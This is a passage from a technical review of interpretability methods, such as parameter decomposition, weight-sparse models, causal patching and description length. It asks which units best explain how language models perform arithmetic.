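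On the network with 100 functions, both methods split the MLP's input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. APD had also split the output weights by function, but SPD produced 50 parts there that were active together on almost every input. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as a single mechanism of rank 50 that copies the neurons' activations into the residual stream. They attribute APD's result to a badly chosen $k$.

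SPD can have the same problem. When the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD also split the output weights into roughly one part per function. The importance values then fell well below 1 and the outputs matched less closely. These are warning signs, but a researcher who overlooked them would again have found 100 mechanisms where there was probably one.

### Separating one variable from ten rules

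The earlier example with ten neurons shows what this approach could add. Deleting neurons has the same effect in both versions of that network, even though all ten neurons read the same circle in one version and each neuron reads its own direction in the other.

In the version with a shared circle, neuron $i$ reads the plane with weights $\cos(36°i)$ and $\sin(36°i)$. We could split these weights by neuron into ten parts, and each digit would need five of them, because five neurons fire. We could also split them by the two axes of the plane. One part would carry the horizontal position to all ten neurons, and the other would carry the vertical position to eight of them. No digit would need more than these two parts, so a penalty on importance favours this split over the one by neuron.

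In the version with separate directions, the neurons read ten perpendicular directions, so at least ten rank-one parts are needed to add up to the weights, rather than two. The number of parts would therefore distinguish the two networks.

Real neurons are harder because they read from thousands of directions, and the weights of a whole group are unlikely to lie exactly in one plane. The method uses the predicted importance to work out which of those directions matter on actual inputs.

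### Small transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers, where a part's importance can depend on the other tokens. They began with a two-layer model trained to repeat the token that had followed an earlier marker. In the expected solution, the token after the marker first records what came before it, and the final position then finds that token and copies it. SPD recovered this circuit with one part in each of five of the six matrices they examined. The sixth, which carries the token's identity, needed eleven parts, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

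They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Only 96 parts were active. Suppressing two parts in the first MLP, which were active on the tokens of Bryant's name, sharply lowered the probability of "basketball". Suppressing one part that was active on "Woods" did the same for "golf". The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had affected only one direction of the association.

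Two sentences are very little data for the method, however. The model's activations on them cover only a small region of the space it normally uses, and the parts can do almost anything outside that region. A part that seems to store one fact could also affect how the model processes many unrelated texts.

### A complete language model

Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, published the first decomposition of a full language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on general text and decomposed all its attention and MLP matrices. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD's random deletions. The adversary searches for the most damaging combination of deletions, but it can delete each part only to the extent that VPD has rated that part unimportant.

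VPD ended up using 9,972 parts, of which an average of 205 were important at each token position. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. Random deletions raised the loss to 2.84, the original's level after 27% of its training. Keeping only the parts with importance above zero raised it to 2.94, the original's level after 12% of training. The decomposition therefore preserves much of the model's ability, but not all of it.

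A stronger adversary does more damage. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160. The researchers don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every possible attack, but it remains unclear how strong the adversary should be.

VPD did not show the feature splitting that affects dictionaries. It used about the same number of parts when the number available ranged from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders used more features when more were available. Extra parts are less useful to VPD because it must be able to switch unimportant parts back on without changing the output. If it split one mechanism into many specialised copies, switching several on together would make the output too large.

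The parts vary more between runs than their number does. When the decomposition was repeated from a different random start, the average similarity between best-matching parts was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. Some of this variation is harmless, because parts that are always active together can divide their shared space in many equivalent ways. Still, weight components are not yet a fixed set of units in the way that neurons are.

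When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. That advantage was no longer consistent when the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same objectives, though VPD generalised better to tests that differed from the training objective.

This model has what researchers often call a "previous-token head", an attention head that attends mostly to the preceding token. But VPD found a pair of parts that produce attention to recent tokens across several heads, and deleting one of the pair greatly reduced that attention. The head is therefore only the most visible piece of a wider mechanism, as a heuristic neuron might be.

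### Six parts or 150

One experiment with VPD is a warning for every study of circuits, whatever unit it uses. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that still predicts "her" when all the others are deleted. Six were enough, and they seemed easy to understand. Four carried information about the gender of "princess" to the next position, and two detected the verb and promoted a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

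The researchers then let an adversary choose which of the other parts to delete, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer, but the full model also contains parts that make other words more likely and parts that counteract those. Deleting everything outside the six parts had removed both kinds.

The researchers needed 150 parts for a circuit meant to withstand an adversary, and the probability still fell to 0.443 under attack. They didn't work out what all 150 parts do.

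The neuron circuits in earlier sections passed only the easier test. Nikankin et al. and Arora et al. both set all the neurons outside their circuits to average values at the same time. Their high faithfulness scores show that the chosen neurons are enough under those conditions, but the neurons left out could still make large contributions that cancel. This matters for the bag of heuristics in particular, because we would expect a short list of readable rules if the search had discarded complicated parts that cancel each other.

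### Decomposing one task at a time

A complete decomposition of a large model would take an enormous amount of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only what a chosen set of inputs needs. For each matrix they write

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ contains everything else. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can delete any amount of $\Delta$, so the parts have to do the work. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ stays fully active. The ordinary text is there to prevent the problem with the two sports sentences, because it discourages parts from interfering with unrelated inputs.

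After some smaller tests, they applied this to the four-layer model and CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The method found 1,638 parts, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these parts behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on English and other programming languages. Many of the parts also matter outside CSS, so the researchers couldn't remove the model's CSS ability by simply deleting all of them. Some parts were very specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

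A more demanding experiment used a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Deleting the parts specific to these lines removed both completions and barely affected other text. But when Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the decomposition without ordinary text, every part they deleted had large side effects.

They then took two pairs of parts and, within each pair, swapped the directions the parts write, leaving the directions they read unchanged. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in natural code. This is good evidence that the parts are real connections in the model, because the training had not optimised for such swaps. But memorised phrases are an easy case, and the researchers warn that the method could miss a mechanism if the model has a second one that does the same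 thing.

### Grounding the parts in activations

The largest model in this line of work is Qwen-3-8B, although only one of its matrices has been decomposed so far. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, pair each rank-one part of the matrix with a sparse-dictionary feature, so that the part is active exactly when the feature is. They train the features to reconstruct the residual stream and the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output, so training doesn't have to rely on effects on the model's final output.

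To test whether the parts had clear meanings, they showed a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing gives a score of 0.20. For a matrix in Qwen's attention layer 17, their method scored 0.57 and VPD 0.22. With their method, deleting selected parts affected the intended features 6.7 times as selectively as deleting random parts, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

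Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, on single matrices in much deeper models than the one its developers had decomposed, so their results may understate how well it can perform. Their own method doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights or to survive deletions in arbitrary combinations, both of which are central requirements of VPD. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, and a transcoder scored slightly higher than their method on the Qwen test (0.60). Their method therefore scales partly by moving back towards dictionaries, and it inherits some of the doubts about them.

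### What a decomposition of arithmetic could show

None of these experiments decomposes the weights that a pretrained language model uses for arithmetic. The results on pronouns, imports and sports facts show that the approach can find mechanisms in real models, but not whether heuristic neurons are fragments of something simpler.

A researcher could test this by using the targeted method, with additions as the chosen inputs, to decompose the layer in Llama-3.1-8B where Feucht and colleagues found 28 important neurons. If each neuron follows its own rule, the decomposition should produce many parts, each connected mainly to one neuron and important only for the sums that fit that neuron's rule. If groups of neurons share a circle, it should produce fewer parts, each connected to a whole group and important for nearly every sum.

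The circles might be hard to tell apart, though. A comment on the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that the method would struggle to separate circuits in one layer that are all active at every position. Every sum corresponds to a point on each of the six circles that Feucht and colleagues describe, so a decomposition might merge the circles into one block, as SPD did with the 50 parts of the output weights. A merged block would still be evidence against separate rules, but it wouldn't reveal the circles' periods.

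Decomposing the weights would also explain only part of the calculation. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two readings, which come from different matrices. Decomposing each matrix could show which directions the neurons read, but it would still leave unexplained how multiplying the readings adds the angles.

### Training models with readable neurons

Another option is to train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) force most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then prune everything that seems unnecessary for a particular task. The remaining circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with few connections between them.

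Models with sparser weights are easier to interpret but less capable at a given size. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. We can also learn little from a sparse model about the neurons of a model like Llama, which was trained without a sparsity constraint on its weights. Gao and colleagues report only preliminary results on using their method to explain existing models.

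A replication from February 2026 confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits that look interpretable, but cast doubt on whether those circuits describe what the models do. It used a task in which the model must choose "he" or "she" to match a name, then a nonsense version in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned the nonsense task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that performed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 units.

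Another test used sentences with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first name. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits relied on it and were almost always wrong on those sentences.

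Some units changed roles. One responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the pruned one. Part of the explanation may be a normalisation step that rescales the residual stream. After pruning removes most of the activity, this step amplifies whatever is left, so a small push towards the right answer becomes a large one.

The replication mostly set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but averages might have given more faithful ones. The replication's criticism applies to the pruning, not the sparse training, so the neurons of these models may still be as readable as they seem. A researcher would have to confirm what those neurons do in the whole model, before pruning.

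## Comparing the descriptions and choosing a unit

Researchers have described addition in language models in terms of neurons, circles, dictionary features and groups of neurons for single digits. Their studies differ in too many ways besides the unit for us to tell which description is best. Arora and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, testing neurons against dictionary features on subject-verb agreement, and most of their design would also work for arithmetic.

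### How to run a fair comparison

The comparison should use the same model, prompts and measure of success for every unit. Llama-3.1-8B is a sensible choice because Feucht and colleagues found both neurons and circles for addition in it, and public dictionaries exist for it. The prompts should include sums that the model gets wrong, since a good description should also predict mistakes. The measure should include the right answer's lead in logits as well as accuracy, because an ablation can cut that lead from 4 to 1 without changing accuracy.

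A fair comparison also uses the same attribution method, which ranks units by their estimated effect, for every type of unit. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and dictionary features by switching to a new attribution method, RelP. It only slightly improved the results for features trained on MLP outputs and didn't improve them for features trained on the residual stream. A researcher who used only the older method would have blamed the neurons for a weakness in the ranking. Neurons also kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers ranked units without matched pairs of prompts.

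The choice of ablation can also favour one unit over another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) gives the example of two neurons whose activations lie evenly around a circle. Mean ablation sets them to the centre of the circle, which the model never produces. If the circle represents last digits, the centre doesn't correspond to any digit. Replacing the activations with those from another prompt avoids this problem but pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. It would be safest to try both methods and see whether the ranking of the units changes.

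The size of a description should include everything it needs, including a formula's adjustable constants. Arora and colleagues allowed a circuit to include a dictionary's reconstruction error as a single unit. In Llama's residual stream, that error is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so it can carry much more information than one neuron's activation. Counting it as one unit favoured the dictionaries, which makes the neurons' equal performance more impressive.

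The test data should contain new sums, not just new prompts. If a researcher fits a description to 34 + 21, then 33 + 22 barely tests it, because the sum is the same. It would be better to leave every pair that adds up to 57, for instance, or to anything from 120 to 129, out of the fitting and use those pairs for testing. A formula with a period of 10 can predict a neuron's activation at 57 from its activations at 47 and 67, but a table with a separate entry for each sum would have no entry for 57.

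Finally, the researcher should find an intervention for which the descriptions predict different results. When Feucht and colleagues moved the answer from "six months after August" into a plain sum, a model that used a circle of twelve months should have produced 2, but Llama produced 14. A similar experiment could test whether the neurons in layer 18 share their circles. Just before this layer, the researcher would turn each of the starting hour's circles one step (180° for period 2, 72° for period 5, 36° for period 10 and so on) to increase the hour by one. Neurons that share these circles should then all take the activations they have when the prompt actually contains the next hour, as in the ten-neuron example. Clock questions would suit this test better than plain sums, because the search could separate their two inputs much more cleanly.

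### Why the published figures are hard to compare

| Study | Model | Unit | Size of the description | Behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | neurons | 3,200 per operator, in 16 layers | faithfulness stays high |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | helix for the first operand | 9 numbers per operand | 86% of the logit rise from patching |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | neurons with a helix formula | 4,587 neurons with 27 constants each | about 75% of performance |
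| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | neurons in six periodic groups | 28, in one layer | 86% of additions correct, against 95% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | dictionary features | about 235 active per token, from 30 million | all, once the dictionary's error is added back |

The counts of 28 and 3,200 neurons come from different tests, so they don't show that 28 neurons can do the work of 3,200. Feucht and colleagues left every other layer intact, while Nikankin and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in 16 layers. The helix has only nine numbers for each operand, but it also needs the nine directions in which GPT-J stores them, which take another 36,864 numbers to write down. This helix describes only one operand, before the model has added anything. The formulas for GPT-J's neurons contain about 124,000 constants in total.

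The last column mixes several measures. Nikankin and colleagues compared logits on prompts that the model answers correctly, whereas Feucht and colleagues counted correct answers on all prompts. Haiku's perfect score follows from how the researchers built the replacement model. The operands also differ, going up to 300 in Nikankin and colleagues' study and up to about 100 in the others. The table omits weight components because none of the decomposition studies covered arithmetic.

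### Many explanations for one network

Even a fair comparison could end in a tie. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of 536 ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates.

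One reason is that a network can compute XOR correctly in many ways. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that only the "or" is true. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. For each of two candidate algorithms, the researchers searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps when swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

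The problem got worse in wider networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected merely because it has one more node than another.

Arithmetic in a language model might be less ambiguous than XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out explanations, while two-digit addition has 10,000. The number of explanations also fell as the researchers trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, and language models learn far more tasks than that. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

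A faithful set of 200 heuristic neurons per layer might therefore not be the only one. It is also unclear whether we need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If two descriptions of Llama agreed about every possible intervention, we could use whichever was more convenient. But separate rules and a shared angle predict different results when a researcher changes the neurons' inputs, so they are not equivalent in this way.

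### How a flexible search can fit any algorithm

A unit of analysis also limits which algorithms a search can find, and without such a limit the search is meaningless. This is the main result of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which describes a search for a variable in terms of an alignment map. An alignment map is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between two prompts, then converts the result back into activations.

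If the map leaves the activations unchanged, the researcher is swapping neurons. If it rotates them, the method is the distributed alignment search that Feucht and colleagues used. But the map could also bend and stretch the space in any reversible way. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions, which are fairly mild, are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from every layer.

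Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input from them, calculate any variable the researcher chooses and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the required answer. The experiment therefore succeeds whether or not the network calculated the variable.

Sutter and colleagues showed this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted untrained language models perfectly. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. The experiment therefore needed the linear restriction to distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

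The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In these experiments, though, the learned maps also worked on held-out prompts of the same kind, so testing on held-out prompts isn't a complete safeguard. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is a useful extra control, whichever unit the researcher prefers.

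How much this matters for language models depends on whether they store variables in ways a linear map would miss. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The circles for numbers are consistent with this because, although an angle is a non-linear function of two coordinates, the plane that contains the circle is a linear subspace, which a rotation can find.

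### How patching can create an effect

Linear searches have problems of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a subspace can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

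The unit $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ also contains the input, but the output does not depend on $h_1$. The unit $h_2$ is dormant (always zero), although changing it would affect the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as expected, but so does patching the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. This second patch changes the hidden activations to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It takes the difference between the two runs in $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, and adds part of it to $h_2$, which does. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input in this direction.

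Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP. Patching this direction reduced the right name's lead by 46.7%, although patching all of the MLP's activations slightly increased the lead. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, since its effect only fell from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

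The hidden layer of an MLP is especially prone to this because it is much larger than the residual stream. In GPT-J, at least 12,288 of the 16,384 hidden dimensions therefore have no effect on the output, and a search can combine them with dormant directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the residual stream, as did Feucht and colleagues, and Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely there. The problem would be a greater concern for someone who looked for a circle directly in the activations of heuristic neurons.

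Geiger and others who developed distributed alignment search disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test to $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. After they removed the part that doesn't affect the output, the patch changed the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer.

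That result depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the remaining direction to length 1. With rescaling, patching along either that direction or the misleading one gives the full 5, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this example. It is more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions can have an effect through the output weights.

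The two teams also disagree about what counts as an effect. The direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues regard this as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that shifts that name's lead by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues think such directions are real facts about the network rather than illusions. That view is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but it is less helpful for studying heuristic neurons, which requires knowing how the model normally reaches its answer.

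### Description length

If several descriptions pass every causal test, we could choose the shortest. The minimum description length principle makes this idea precise. In the version given by *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the total length of a description is

$$L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

Here $D$ is the data, such as the activations of some neurons, and $M$ is a proposed description of them. $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the description, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to correct its errors. A crude rule has a small $L(M)$ and a large $L(D \mid M)$, while a complete table of activations has a large $L(M)$ and a small $L(D \mid M)$.

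For example, in the ten-neuron network from earlier, each neuron fires for five of the ten last digits. A rule such as "fires for digits from 4 to 8" takes about 7 bits, because it names two digits. Corrections that give the exact activations, at 8 bits each, add 40 bits per neuron, so the ten neurons take about 470 bits in total. The cosine formula needs only an angle for each neuron, or 80 bits in total, plus the bits used to state the formula once.

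The result depends on the length of the formula, and so on the language of the description. If cosine is a built-in function, the formula might take 100 bits, for a total of 180. If we have to define cosine from scratch, the formula might take 500 bits, and the total of 580 is longer than the list of rules. The choice of language matters less when many neurons share the formula. For 100 neurons, the rules would take 4,700 bits, while the description using the formula would take 1,300 even if we had to define cosine. The list of rules could also be shortened by stating the five activations only once, but it would then describe copies of a single pattern.

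Bits are a better measure than the number of units or the size of the weights. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that even a very small weight can hold a lot of information in its decimal places. A single coordinate with unlimited precision could store the whole addition table.

Researchers already apply this criterion to different units. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses it for sparse autoencoders and reports several cases in which the shortest description also had more intuitive features. In their work on attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues define a network's mechanisms as the parts that give the shortest total description of its behaviour for each input.

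But a method that gives a short description of one thing can give a long description of another. In their later work on a complete language model, Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they want a short description of the computation, but minimise the length of the description of the weights used on each input. They treat the second as a proxy for the first, and don't claim that it is the best proxy. Dictionaries have a similar limitation, because they minimise the length of the description of activations. Each method could therefore give the shorter description when judged by its own measure.

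Prequential coding avoids part of the problem by testing descriptions on new data. The researcher fits a description to some of the data, predicts the next item, records how many bits it takes to correct the prediction, and then fits again. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains that this removes the need to write down the description or measure its complexity. For arithmetic, the researcher could reveal the sums in random order and see whether rules or circles better predict a neuron's next activation. The result would still depend on how the researcher fits each description to the data.

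### The case for each unit

The disagreement about units is partly about terminology, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that the many meanings of "feature" reflect a real dispute about the right level of analysis.

Arora and colleagues recommend trying neurons first. Neurons require no extra training, leave no reconstruction error and exist at every checkpoint, so researchers can follow them as a model develops. Some are also useful individually. Adjusting one neuron in Llama made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the researchers' examples. They add that neurons may work better in newer architectures, because gated MLPs and models that send each input to a few specialised MLPs both encourage sparse activity. The main objection to using neurons is still the size of the circuits, and Arora and colleagues accept that researchers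 need better ways to group them.

People who prefer learned features point out that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature can be any direction, including that of a single neuron, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes features as the more expressive unit. Features can also reveal quantities that nobody thought to look for, such as Haiku's count of characters in a line. However, Hu and colleagues call features underdetermined as mechanisms, because dictionaries are not unique. Dictionaries also need a lot of computing power, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* warns that they may not carry over after a model is substantially fine-tuned or edited.

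A geometric description can explain many neurons or features at once, as the curve for Haiku's character count does. Establishing this requires causal tests, because a shape can be present without taking part in the calculation, as Feucht and colleagues concluded about Llama's circle of months. The drawback of searching for named variables is that the researcher must start with a hypothesis. As *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out, a poor score doesn't show what is wrong with the hypothesis.

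Weight components come from the model itself and can span many neurons, so they could show whether heuristic neurons are fragments of larger units. The evidence for this so far comes from small models and other tasks.

Researchers can also use several units and check them against each other. Méloux and colleagues favour this as one response to their results, because an explanation that satisfies several criteria is more trustworthy than one that does very well on a single score. Feucht and colleagues took this approach, moving from subspaces to circles and then to neurons. Agreement between units is most convincing when the methods could have disagreed, but theirs were only partly independent because they used the subspace to select the neurons.

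The right unit might also be missing from the list. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* presents evidence that networks often multiply a vector for a thing by a vector for its role. In arithmetic, this would mean multiplying a vector for 7 by one for "first operand". None of the studies in the table looked for such products.

### Choosing a unit for a purpose

According to Mueller and colleagues, the main trade-off in choosing a unit is that finer units give more detail but are more numerous. How much detail is useful depends on the researcher's goal.

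Neurons are a useful place to start when locating a fault, because ranking them takes little compute and can narrow the search to a few layers. A named variable is then better for finding out which quantity is wrong. For example, patching the intermediate sum showed that Llama's wrong answers about months often came from the conversion, not the addition. If nobody has a good guess about the intermediate steps, a graph of dictionary features is a more promising start.

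Editing a fact doesn't require knowing where the model stores it. Earlier researchers had found that a simple change to a weight matrix can alter a fact even if the model doesn't seem to store it there. Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that the edit can act through a dormant direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to change the answer. For a lasting change, weight components are a natural unit because they are what the editor will modify. Researchers have already used them to swap two memorised completions with few side effects.

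The editor still has to check related tasks, whichever unit they use. The 28 neurons that Llama uses for sums also help it with months, weekdays and hours, so changing them to repair addition could damage its answers about dates.

A formula is most valuable for predicting behaviour on unseen inputs. The label "150 to 180" lets us predict that a neuron will fire for new pairs of numbers in that range, but not how strongly it will fire at 152 compared with 165. Circles allow more detailed predictions, including which wrong answers are likely, such as the answers exactly 100 too large that Feucht and colleagues observed.

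A formula can fail abruptly outside the numbers used to fit it, as GPT-J's helix might for numbers above 99. To predict what happens with such numbers, the researcher should prefer whichever description does best on numbers left out of the fit, even if another is easier to read.
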